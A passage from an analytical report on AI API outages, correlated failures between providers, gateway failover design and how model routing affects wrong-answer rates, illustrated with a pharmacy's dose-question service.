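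The outage of 10 June 2025 was partial but lasted longer. It began late the previous evening with a routine operating system update on the cloud-hosted GPU servers that run OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the update restarted the program that manages each server's network connections, and this program then conflicted with a networking agent that OpenAI had installed. The conflict removed the servers' routes, the entries that determine where network traffic goes. This disconnected the servers, so OpenAI had less capacity to run its models.

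Two hours later, only about 5% of requests were failing, as OpenAI redistributed the load. Errors were worst from 2 to 8 a.m. Pacific time, peaking at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly, so engineers had to reinstall the servers' system software. The API was fully back at 12:30 p.m., 13 hours after the outage began.

Even at the peak, three out of four API requests succeeded, so retrying a failed request would often have worked. But OpenAI was short of working servers, and retries compete with other customers' requests for the remaining capacity. A provider on separate infrastructure would have added servers unaffected by the update. A customer's gateway would have needed to send it only the requests that failed at OpenAI, at most about a quarter of the total.

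A second provider is well suited to infrastructure faults like these, which seem to be common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the leading cause of incidents in language model services at Microsoft. In Wu's registry, 20% of the model developers' disruptions with a stated cause came from changes to software or configuration, and 19% came from overload. The largest share, 27%, came from upstream cloud services, which a second provider may also use. These percentages are uncertain because 95% of the developers' status reports give no cause.

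### What the uptime records show

The main providers publish their own uptime figures, usually for the last 90 days, as OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) do on their status pages. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* record the figures those pages showed at other times.

| Service | Period | Reported uptime | Downtime per 90 days | Recorded by |
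|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI APIs | 90 days to early September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours | Notebookcheck |
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours | Uptime Institute |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours | Anthropic |
| Claude API | 90 days to early September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 hours | Notebookcheck |

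The 99.5% in the worked example is therefore realistic for the Claude API. With the September figures for both companies, the formula gives a joint downtime of 23 seconds in 90 days. By these figures, a Claude customer who added OpenAI as a backup would avoid nearly 11 hours of downtime a quarter, while an OpenAI customer who added Claude would avoid just over one hour.

When a provider is down for 13 minutes per 90 days, as OpenAI was, a gateway could even add more downtime than it removes. OpenRouter's two outages in February 2026, within the period that figure covers, lasted 73 minutes in total. OpenRouter maintains that its worst-case uptime is better than any single provider's, but a customer who used OpenAI directly that winter may have had less downtime.

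The published figures probably understate downtime. OpenAI notes that its percentages are averages over all models, customer tiers and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. Wu's registry records 887 hours of disruption for OpenAI's developer services over 22 months and 838 hours for Anthropic's, or between 5% and 6% of the time for each. The two companies are almost level in the registry, whereas the status pages show about a tenth as much downtime for OpenAI's API as for the Claude API.

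Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. Wu counts the full length of an incident even if it affected only one model or a small share of requests, and some of the incidents may overlap. A status page that averages over many models can make one model's total failure look minor. The pharmacy depends on one model at each provider, so its own figure could lie anywhere between those from the two sources.

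The uncertainty matters more for a pair of providers than for one, because the formula multiplies their shares of downtime. If each provider were down 5% of the time instead of 0.5%, a single provider's downtime would increase tenfold, but the joint downtime would increase a hundredfold, from 13 minutes a year to 22 hours.

User complaints suggest that reliability got worse in early 2026. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of outage reports that people in the US submitted to the website Downdetector. The network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which one of four AI apps drew more than ten times its usual number of reports. It found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Growth in the number of users could explain part of the rise, since more users file more reports.

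### What gateways and their customers measured

Customers see more failures than status pages suggest. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software, found that 5% of calls to language models failed in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits caused 60% of the failures in February and almost a third in March. A customer who exceeds a quota gets an error even when the provider is working normally, so uptime figures may not include these failures. A second provider brings a second quota, a benefit that the formula for downtime leaves out.

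Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers seven months of traffic up to April 2026, reports that about 3.5% of requests succeeded only after the first attempt hit an error, a rate limit or a timeout and the gateway sent the request elsewhere. Those requests contained 5.1% of the tokens, because long requests run into limits and timeouts more often.

Vercel's self-reported 3.5% does not measure downtime removed, because some of the requests it counts would have succeeded on a second attempt at the same provider. It also excludes requests that failed at every provider, so it does not show the availability that customers ended up with.

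On a marketing page, Vercel also reports results from two customers. Zo Computer's retry rate fell from 7.5% to 0.34% after it stopped calling providers directly. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran both setups side by side for a week and saw 43.8% fewer API errors with Vercel's gateway. Cline's is the better test because both setups faced the same outages. Its reduction is far smaller than the 99.5% in the worked example. This may be partly because some API errors, such as those from malformed requests, can't be fixed by a backup, and Cline's existing setup may already have had some failover.

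Salesforce's gateway retries failed OpenAI requests with the same model on Azure OpenAI, and it has a circuit breaker for longer outages. If at least 40% of its OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, the gateway sends everything to Azure. It returns to OpenAI after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered, and this delay keeps it from switching back and forth during a partial recovery. An outage like the one in December 2024 would probably have tripped the breaker. The one in June 2025 might not have, since API errors peaked at about 25%, but the gateway could still have retried each failed request on Azure.

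Salesforce says this design gives Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, 99.99% availability, which would allow 53 minutes of downtime a year. On 10 October 2025, some customers lost access to Agentforce for at least four hours, according to Salesforce's notices in IsDown's *Outage in Salesforce* (2025). Salesforce traced the problem to a change in its own code, so the backup for OpenAI did not protect against it.

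### Losing a model by government order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two working models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had released them three days earlier, according to Asia Times.

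The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find anything the method revealed. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

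The models were therefore unavailable for more than 18 days, or about 440 hours. That is 100 times as long as the December 2024 outage and ten times the annual downtime of a provider with 99.5% availability. With no other downtime, their availability for the year would have been 95%.

Anthropic's status page showed 99.46% uptime for the Claude API over the 90 days before 26 August, or less than 12 hours of downtime. That period includes the whole withdrawal of Fable 5, so Anthropic evidently did not count the withdrawal as an outage. A customer who relied on Fable 5 could have had much more downtime than the page showed.

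Customers had no useful warning of either the technical outages or the June 2026 withdrawal. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company announced the withdrawal the same day. In a technical outage, customers may not know at first whether the provider is at fault, but its engineers are working on a repair that usually takes hours. In the withdrawal, customers knew at once that the models were gone and that retrying was pointless, but nobody could tell them when the models would return, because that depended on the government. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible.

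The withdrawal also called for a different backup from the one that would have helped in OpenAI's outages.

| Event | Another model from the same provider | The same model on another company's infrastructure | Another provider with its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 (over 4 hours) | No: all services suffered | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI, June 2025 (13 hours for the API) | Unreliable: the shortage of servers affected many models | Probably | Probably |
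| Anthropic, June 2026 (over 18 days) | Yes: Anthropic's other models stayed available | No: the order covered the models themselves | Yes |

Salesforce's fallback uses the same model on a second cloud, so it would not help against an order that covers the model. In June 2026, an older Claude model would have been enough, and a customer could have reached it through the same account.

The backup also has to do more during a long loss. A pharmacy can tolerate a slower or more expensive model for four hours, and its staff can take over the difficult questions. Over 18 days, the backup becomes the main model and needs a quota and a budget for the full traffic. The operator also has to move the missing model out of first place in the fallback chain. Otherwise the gateway will retry it whenever a cooldown ends, and some customers will wait for an attempt that will fail.

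## How separate providers fail together

Even if the pharmacy's backup uses a different model and has enough quota and budget for the full traffic, both providers can still fail in the same hour. Rival AI companies rent computing capacity from one another, depend on the same few cloud and network companies, and receive each other's customers when one of them goes down.

### Adding shared causes to the estimate

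Two providers that are each down 0.5% of the time are down together for 13 minutes a year if their outages are independent. The *beta-factor model*, a standard correction in reliability engineering, splits each provider's downtime in two. A share β comes from causes that take down both providers at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one of them. If each provider is down for a share *q* of the time, both are down for roughly

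$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

The first term is not squared because a single event is enough to produce it. The second term applies the formula for independent outages to the remaining downtime.

With *q* at 0.5% and β at 10%, the first term is 4.4 hours a year and the second is 11 minutes, so the pair is down for about 4.6 hours a year instead of 13 minutes. The table shows other values of β, and what a third provider would add if the shared causes took it down too.

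| β | Two providers down together, per year | All three down together, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 0.5% | 26 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 27% | 11.9 hours | 11.8 hours |

Joint downtime doubles if β is only 0.5%, meaning that one minute in 200 of a provider's downtime has a shared cause. Once β reaches 10%, a third provider barely reduces joint downtime, so a customer gains more from replacing a backup that shares A's weak points than from adding another that shares them too.

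Nobody knows the right β for any pair of AI providers. The 27% in the last row is the share attributed to upstream cloud services in Wu's registry. It is probably too high for the cloud alone, since a cloud failure at A counts toward β only if it also affects B. But providers also share things other than clouds. The model is also crude because it treats every outage as total.

The gateway comes on top of this. A request needs the gateway and at least one provider, which engineers describe as parts *in series*, so the availabilities multiply:

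$$A_{\text{total}} = g \times \Big(1 - \beta q - \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2\Big)$$

Here *g* is the gateway's own availability. If the gateway is down for two hours a year, total annual downtime rises to about 6.6 hours. That is 85% less than the 44 hours with provider A alone, but most of the remaining downtime comes from shared causes that changing the fallback chain's retries or timeouts would not remove.

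### The morning of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were all failing at once. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together, as Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026).

Claude was affected first. According to WIRED, Anthropic began reporting errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates kept by the monitoring service Pulsetic, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 6:41 and soon listed seven affected models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1. Two hours after the first alert, all but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had recovered.

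Grok, which SpaceXAI (also called xAI) develops, went down at 6:30. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex followed more than an hour later.

| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (Pacific time) | 6:23 a.m. | 6:30 a.m. | 7:43 a.m. |
| End | 9:16 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. for the fault OpenAI described; 9:55 a.m. on its status page |
| Cause the company gave | An "infrastructure issue" | An outage at its computing center in Memphis | A "routing error" |
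| API affected? | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

Sources differ on when OpenAI's outage ended. A spokesperson told WIRED that engineers had a fix in place by 8:17. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows an incident on OpenAI's status page from 7:58 to 9:55, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a second period of errors after the routing fault. All three services were failing together for 34 minutes by the spokesperson's account, or 78 minutes by the status pages.

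The last row of the table matters most to a customer with a gateway. Xinhua reports that the outages reached the Claude API and Grok's APIs in the eastern and western United States, but OpenAI's incident covered ChatGPT and Codex. A pharmacy with Claude as provider A and OpenAI's API as provider B may have had normal service that morning, while one that paired Claude with Grok could have had trouble with both providers for two hours and 46 minutes.

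#### The Memphis connection

Claude and Grok share computing sites. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that after the Grok outage, SpaceXAI apologized to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", but SpaceXAI did not name those partners.

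SpaceXAI did not say which Memphis site had failed. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions the lease of Colossus 1, but if Anthropic uses all of that site, a failure confined to it should have left Grok running. The larger Colossus 2 would explain the outages better, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool company Cursor as users. If Colossus 2 did fail, Cursor could have been one of the unnamed partners. A fault in something that serves both sites, such as a network link, could also explain the outages.

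The timing also suggests a connection. In Wu's registry, a disruption to Anthropic's developer services begins about every 53 hours on average. If these disruptions started at random times, the chance of one starting within seven minutes of a given Grok outage would be about 1 in 230. The real odds are less extreme, because outages may cluster in working hours and people look for an explanation only after noticing a coincidence. Still, the seven-minute gap, the lease and the apology together make a shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages more likely than not.

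That the two outages shared a cause remains an inference. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED, and its phrase "infrastructure issue" could describe a fault at any of its sites, since the company also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The order of events is weak evidence. Anthropic's first alert came before SpaceXAI's, but a status page records when a company reports a problem, not when the problem began. Claude also recovered 49 minutes before Grok, which could mean that the faults were separate or that Anthropic moved its work elsewhere.

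There is much less reason to connect OpenAI with the other two. According to the registry, Anthropic has some disruption 5% to 6% of the time, so about one in twenty OpenAI faults would begin during one by chance alone. The cause OpenAI gave has no evident link to Memphis. The incident's status updates mention only elevated errors and a mitigation, but OpenAI has since added a write-up.

Early speculation about the overlapping ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages focused on large cloud and network companies, including Microsoft's Azure. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were operating normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no broad event on Azure's public dashboard, and ITPro found no reported downtime at Amazon's or Google's clouds. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini,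 but Google's service history showed no incident. None of the companies linked the outages, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

Whether the outages on the morning of 3 September shared a cause matters for predicting the next joint outage. Notebookcheck recorded 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over 90 days and 99.4% for claude.ai, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. At those rates, independent outages would overlap for about three minutes in 90 days. The 78 minutes on 3 September equal a sixth of ChatGPT's downtime in that period. A β of 10% is not pessimistic if the outages shared a cause, but if they coincided by chance, the overlap gives no reason to raise β.

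### Clouds and networks that rivals share

The cause of an outage six weeks earlier is much clearer. OpenAI (2026) reported elevated errors in ChatGPT, Codex and its API from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July 2026. It blamed an unnamed infrastructure provider. According to OpenAI, the provider's system included more devices than intended in routine network maintenance and removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI's services could then no longer reach systems they depended on.

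OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic out of the region at 8:49, and the first recovery came at 11:16. Then the provider's automatic defenses against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a network with traffic, switched on in more regions and dropped legitimate traffic, causing a second wave of errors.

The unnamed provider was almost certainly Microsoft, because an Azure outage on the same day began at the same minute and its cause matches in detail. Petri's *Microsoft* reports that the outage began in the West US region at 7:44 a.m., after a maintenance error removed network routes from too many devices. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) reports that it blocked traffic into and out of the region for nearly five hours and that many other online services failed with it.

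Customers who, like Salesforce, use Azure OpenAI as the backup for OpenAI can lose both at once. The two services nominally had different infrastructure, but on 23 July they probably shared a network. OpenAI was failing, apparently because of Azure's network, and any Azure OpenAI deployment in West US was unreachable from outside the region. A deployment elsewhere would have been safer, though the second wave could have reached some other regions too.

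OpenAI had two smaller incidents in the same week that also started with maintenance on rented infrastructure. On 19 July, it lost capacity for an internal service in one region, and some ChatGPT conversations would not load for about an hour. OpenAI traced logins that failed on 21 July to unintended maintenance by an infrastructure provider, which disrupted a database behind OpenAI's identity services. People who had already signed in could continue, and the API's completions were not directly affected, so a gateway that calls the API with a stored key would have kept working. Two customers of the same company can therefore have different values of β, depending on which parts of the service they use.

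Competing AI providers that share no data centers can still fail together if they depend on the same network service. On 18 November 2025, a Cloudflare outage disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and much of the rest of the web. Cloudflare traced the outage to a configuration file for its bot-detection software. The file had doubled in size and exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software on machines across Cloudflare's network. The models did not cause the outage, but many users could not reach them. The two services' failures had an established common cause, unlike the outages of September 2026.

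The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025 affected AI companies unevenly. A fault in Amazon's automated system for managing DNS made a widely used database unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. The AI search company Perplexity went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS. An application hosted in that region could also have failed, no matter how many backup model providers it had.

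### Customers who all switch at once

One provider's outage can also cause another's. If enough customers switch to a second provider during the outage, their requests can overload it, even if the two companies share no equipment.

The usual example happened on 4 June 2024. ChatGPT had already been down overnight, and at 7:14 a.m. Pacific time it failed again for almost three hours. OpenAI (2024) traced the fault to a database that ChatGPT relied on. The service that manages connections to the database had set off surges of traffic, and the database stopped responding. Engineers tried restarting it, and eventually blocked all traffic to ChatGPT so they could replace the database with a replica.

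Claude and Perplexity went down the same morning as ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* reports that both were back by about 9:10 a.m. Pacific time, an hour before ChatGPT, although Perplexity still had intermittent trouble. Perplexity's site displayed an over-capacity message citing a surge in requests, as would be expected if ChatGPT's users had gone there. Claude's error message referred to a problem rendering the page, which could have resulted from overload or many other causes.

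OpenAI's explanation makes a common cause unlikely, because a fault in ChatGPT's database would not directly affect Anthropic or Perplexity. The other outages could still have been caused by traffic displaced from ChatGPT, or they could have been a coincidence. Displaced traffic is a good guess for Perplexity's outage but a weaker one for Claude's, and neither Perplexity nor Anthropic had explained its outage when Tech Newsday reported on it.

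According to ITPro, some users suggested in September 2026 that people who could not reach Grok or Claude had overwhelmed OpenAI. This is possible, since extra load can expose a routing fault. But OpenAI's trouble began 73 minutes after Grok's, and OpenAI did not mention a surge.

A small calculation shows how easily an overload could happen. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the normal traffic of the two providers, *h* the spare capacity at B as a share of its normal traffic, and *f* the share of A's traffic that moves to B. Provider B is overloaded when

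$$f\,L_A > h\,L_B$$

If provider A normally handles three times as much traffic as provider B, and B can handle 20% more than its normal traffic, B runs out of capacity once about 7% of A's traffic moves to it. A small provider is therefore a risky fallback for a large one, unless few other customers have chosen the same fallback.

Gateways probably make *f* larger. In 2024, a person who found ChatGPT down had to think of an alternative and open another site. A gateway moves all of an application's requests within seconds, and gateways at thousands of companies may fall back to the same two or three providers. Failover can therefore work badly when everyone has it, even if it works well for one customer. Retry storms would add to the load.

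The beta-factor model handles displaced traffic poorly because it treats β as a fixed property of two providers. The danger from displaced traffic grows with the size of A's outage and the number of other customers who also plan to switch to B. A pharmacy can partly protect itself by paying B for reserved capacity. An ordinary quota protects it less, because it limits what the pharmacy may send but does not guarantee that B can serve it.

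### The gateway as a common cause

Every request in the pharmacy's system passes through the gateway, so a fault there has the same effect as an outage at all the providers at once. OpenRouter's outages in August 2025 and February 2026 were of this kind. Even if the models behind it were working, customers without a direct connection could not use them.

A gateway also depends on suppliers, and a provider may depend on the same ones. Barua notes that programs running entirely inside Azure's West US region were not affected on 23 July. If the pharmacy's gateway had been in that region, with the pharmacy's website elsewhere and provider B on another cloud, the gateway would have kept running but could not have received requests from the website or sent them to B.

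Users can find it hard to tell a gateway's fault from a provider's. On 5 September 2026, Duke University's IT office confirmed a service issue with the university's AI gateway and marked it resolved that evening. One of its updates concerned Anthropic models, so the problem may have started at a provider even though the office reported it as a gateway issue.

An attack on the gateway could do more lasting damage than an outage. In March 2026, attackers reportedly compromised the LiteLLM package, the gateway code that developers download and install. A gateway normally stores a secret key for each provider's API and handles the text of every request. Malicious code inside it could copy all the keys at once. The operator would then have to shut the gateway down, install a clean version and replace every key. The pharmacy could lose access to both provider A and provider B while their status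 pages showed no problem.

A second gateway helps only if its code, keys and hosting differ from those of the first. A simpler precaution is a direct connection from the application to one provider, with its own key stored outside the gateway. The application would lose automatic failover while using that connection, but it would keep working if the gateway failed.

### Dependencies that customers cannot see

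To estimate β, a pharmacy would need to know where each provider runs its models and what those sites depend on. Providers publish little of this information, even after an outage.

During the failure of 23 July, customers first learned of the problem from OpenAI's status page at 8:36 a.m., 52 minutes after it began. More than an hour later, OpenAI added that it was working with a downstream infrastructure provider. BTW Media listed what was still unknown at 10:23: the provider's name, the cause, the region, the rate of failed requests and the number of customers affected. OpenAI's later write-up explains the cause in detail but doesn't name the provider. Customers could identify the provider only because Microsoft published its own account of an outage that began in the same minute.

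Anthropic's explanations of outages can be too brief to show which infrastructure failed. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that a network problem "within our infrastructure" disrupted two models on 26 and 27 March, and that engineers fixed it by moving the work to healthy infrastructure. The quoted phrase could mean machines Anthropic owns, machines it rents in Memphis or part of a public cloud. A customer with a backup on a public cloud would want to know whether the problem was in that cloud.

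Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clearly established cause, companies cannot accurately assess "systemic risk, dependency concentration, or recurrence likelihood". Outsiders can work out some dependencies. Epoch AI, for example, can list the users of Colossus 2 because it tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company announcements. But outsiders can know that Anthropic uses a site without knowing which Claude models run there or whether those models could run elsewhere if the site failed.

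Providers have understandable reasons for the secrecy. Contracts may be confidential, and attackers would want a precise map of critical sites. A map would also go out of date quickly, since providers move work between sites, as Anthropic did in March. A more limited disclosure would still be useful. For each model, a provider could name the clouds, regions and network services whose loss would interrupt it, and state how much of the normal traffic would survive each loss. Customers could then check whether two providers' lists share any entries. If Anthropic said whether Memphis was involved on 3 September, that would settle most of the question about Claude and Grok.

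#### What a failover test can show

The pharmacy can test its own failover by blocking provider A at the gateway for an hour and sending real questions to B. This would reveal an expired key, a quota that is too small or a parameter that B rejects. It would not reveal a shared cause of failure, because everything A and B both depend on keeps working during the test. It also would not show whether B could handle the traffic from A's other customers if A went down.

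The pharmacy can also send a short test prompt to both providers every minute and count how often they fail together. This measures the chance that B is down when A is down, which is what the pharmacy needs to know, without any information from the providers. But outages are rare. If A has 16 outages a year and B fails during 10% of them, there is a 19% chance that B will work through all 16. After a year of testing, the pharmacy could then conclude that the two providers fail independently, when it should expect joint downtime closer to five hours a year than to the 13 minutes that independence implies.

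Pooling the records of many customers would not solve this, because they would all have observed the same 16 outages. A longer history would help more. Wu's registry has 303 disruptions for Anthropic alone, which is enough to count how many overlapped with disruptions at other providers. However, the way it counts partial faults would exaggerate the overlap.

Only the companies that run the infrastructure can test a shared cause directly, by cutting off a region and observing what stops. After the July outage, OpenAI said it would expand its tests of how its services recover when a region's traffic is lost or a dependency fails. If OpenAI published the results, customers could learn which failures it can withstand by itself, but not what happens to a rival that uses the same region, unless both companies ran the test at the same time.

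## What routing does to the rate of wrong answers

The gateway doesn't call provider B for the questions that A's model gets wrong, so B's performance on those questions doesn't change the share of wrong answers. B's performance during A's outages does determine how much downtime the pharmacy has left.

### The error rate is a weighted average

Suppose the pharmacy's gateway sends each question to one model and passes on the answer. Let $w_i$ be the share of questions that model *i* answers, and $e_i$ its error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong. Every wrong answer comes from exactly one model, so the total is the sum of each model's own mistakes, and the expected error rate is

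$$E = \sum_i w_i\, e_i$$

This is the average of the models' error rates, weighted by traffic.

Say A's model answers 99.5% of questions and gets 4% of those wrong, while B's model answers the rest and gets 6% wrong. Out of 100,000 questions, A answers 99,500 and gets 3,980 wrong, and B answers 500 and gets 30 wrong. Customers receive 4,010 wrong answers, or 4.01%.

The formula has no term for the chance that both models are wrong on the same question. With these error rates, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to 4% without customers noticing a difference.

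| How the models' mistakes overlap | Both wrong on the same question | A's mistakes that B would have avoided | Wrong answers customers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | All | 4.01% |
| As often as independence predicts | 0.24% | 94% | 4.01% |
| B is wrong wherever A is | 4% | None | 4.01% |

Even perfectly independent models therefore don't correct each other's errors in this arrangement. The overall error rate is an average of the two providers' rates, so it can't fall below A's 4% while B's rate is higher. Replacing B's model with an error-free one would lower the overall rate only from 4.01% to 3.98%. Improving A's model from 4% to 3.9% would lower it to 3.91%.

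During outages, the backup answers 500 customers who would otherwise have seen an error message, 470 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly. That is usually better than showing all 500 an error, but for a question about doses, an error message that sends the customer to a pharmacist may be better than a wrong answer.

The overlap would matter if the gateway called B *because of* A's answer, for example after a dose rule rejected it, or if several models voted on each answer.

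#### When outages and hard questions coincide

The 4.01% figure is based on the assumption that outages are unrelated to how hard the questions are, so each model's usual error rate holds for the questions it gets. This may not be quite true, because long requests fail more often in Vercel's data and may also be harder.

Suppose the 500 questions that reach B are so hard that A would have got 8% of them wrong and B gets 12% wrong. The questions left for A are easier, so its error rate falls slightly, and the overall rate is 4.02%. A backup that answers 0.5% of the questions can't change the overall error rate by more than half a percentage point, however hard or easy those questions are.

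The backup's error rate matters more the longer the backup is in use. If A's model were unavailable for 18 days of the year, as Claude Fable 5 was in 2026, B would answer about 5% of the questions and the overall error rate would be 4.1%.

### Routers that predict which model will be right

Some routers are designed to break that assumption. A *quality-based router* sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, which can lower the average rate of wrong answers.

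Suppose half the pharmacy's questions are about doses and half are about drug interactions. A's model is wrong on 2% of the dose questions and 6% of the interaction questions, or 4% overall. B's is wrong on 9% and 3%, or 6% overall. A router that sends dose questions to A and interaction questions to B gets an error rate of 2.5%, even though B's model is worse overall. The weighted average still applies, but each model's error rate now covers only the questions the router sends it.

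According to Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, most routers estimate each model's chance of answering the question correctly and pick the model with the highest estimate. One of the simplest methods, k-nearest neighbors, finds similar questions in a training set and picks the model that answered them correctly most often. Lu and colleagues found that this method did about as well as far more elaborate ones.

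Accuracy gains from routing have been modest so far. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on ten datasets with 13 large models from 2025. The best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5, the best single model. GPT-5 averaged about 66%, so this relative gain was less than three percentage points. Several routers did no better than GPT-5 alone, and OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% below it. The comparison with OpenRouter is uneven because its router uses its own list of models, but that list included GPT-5, so the router could have roughly matched GPT-5 by choosing it every time.

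Much of the available gain seems to come from recognizing the type of task. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, GPT-5 scored 15.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 34.6%. Based on the scores Li and colleagues report, using the best model for each dataset would have beaten GPT-5's average by about 3.2 points, slightly more than the best router did.

#### Why routers miss most of the possible gain

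Researchers compare routers with an *oracle*, an imaginary router that always picks a correct answer when any model has one. Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the oracle. The routers mostly chose whichever model was strongest overall, even on hard questions that only a few models got right. Combining ten times as much training data with a larger model for representing the questions and further training of that model raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

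Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate two quantities that explain the gap. The oracle's gain over the best single model is

$$G_{\text{out}} = P(\text{the best model is wrong and at least one other is right})$$

The most that a router could gain by looking only at the question, $G_Z$, lies between zero and $G_{\text{out}}$, and it can be zero even when $G_{\text{out}}$ is large. If the pharmacy's two models make independent errors, the oracle is wrong only on the 0.24% of questions that both models get wrong, a gain of 3.76 points. But if the questions that A's model gets wrong look just like the ones it gets right, a router can do no better than choose A every time, which gains nothing. Behavioral diversity therefore helps a router only if the differences between the models are predictable from the question.

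In experiments with eight small open-weight models on four benchmarks, the oracle's gain was 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best practical router achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of it. Some of the oracle's gain is probably luck that no router could predict. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and if eight models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time.

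#### Choosing a model is not checking its answer

A quality-based router chooses a model before any model has answered. If B's model had a better record on dose questions, the router might have sent Tuesday's paracetamol question to B, and the customer would have been safer. But if it had chosen A, it would have relayed the approval of 2,000 mg just as the ordinary gateway did, because nothing checks the answer afterward.

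Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need part of a model's answer to do much better. Shihab and colleagues separate information in the question from information in answers because using answers requires running at least one model before the router can decide.

### Splitting traffic limits how many people a fault reaches

An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed over time. A model can acquire a fault suddenly; a new version might start approving double doses, for example. The fault reaches all customers at once if they all use that model, but only half of them if the other half use a different one.

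Suppose the pharmacy splits its customers equally between A and B, and each model has a serious fault on 10% of days. A real model's rate would be far lower, but 10% keeps the numbers simple.

| Arrangement | Days out of 100 when no one is exposed | Half are exposed | Everyone is exposed | Average share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Equal split, independent faults | 81 | 18 | 1 | 10% |
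| Equal split, both faulty on 5 days | 85 | 10 | 5 | 10% |
| Equal split, every fault shared | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10% |

The average is the same in every row, as expected from the weighted average. If faults are independent, the split makes the worst case ten times rarer but raises the number of days when some customers are exposed from 10 to 19. The benefit shrinks as the models share more of their faults, and disappears when they share all of them.

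So the correlation that was missing from the average comes back in the spread. For an equal split among *n* models, each faulty with probability *p*, the variance of the share of customers exposed is

$$p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two models' faults. Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the third row of the table *ρ* is about 0.44, so even a split among a hundred such models would leave at least 44% of the variance of a single model.

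On ordinary days, an equal split produces more wrong answers than using B only as a backup. With error rates of 4% for A and 6% for B, the average is 5% under an equal split and 4.01% with B as a backup. At 100,000 questions a week, that is 990 more wrong answers. The equal split makes sense only if harm grows faster than the number of people affected at once, as it might if hundreds of customers with the same bad advice would overwhelm the pharmacists or a poison helpline.

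A split can also help people find a fault. If the pharmacy assigns customers to models at random, and complaints rise among A's customers but not among B's, that suggests a fault in A's model. Someone has to count the complaints for this to work, but fixing the fault sooner would also reduce the average harm.

The pharmacy has to assign each customer to one model. If the gateway instead picks a model at random for each question, a customer who asks ten questions has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding the faulty model.

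#### A backup that waits for an outage

A fallback chain doesn't give this protection, even if it contains the same two models. Only one of them answers at a time, so a fault in that model can reach every customer.

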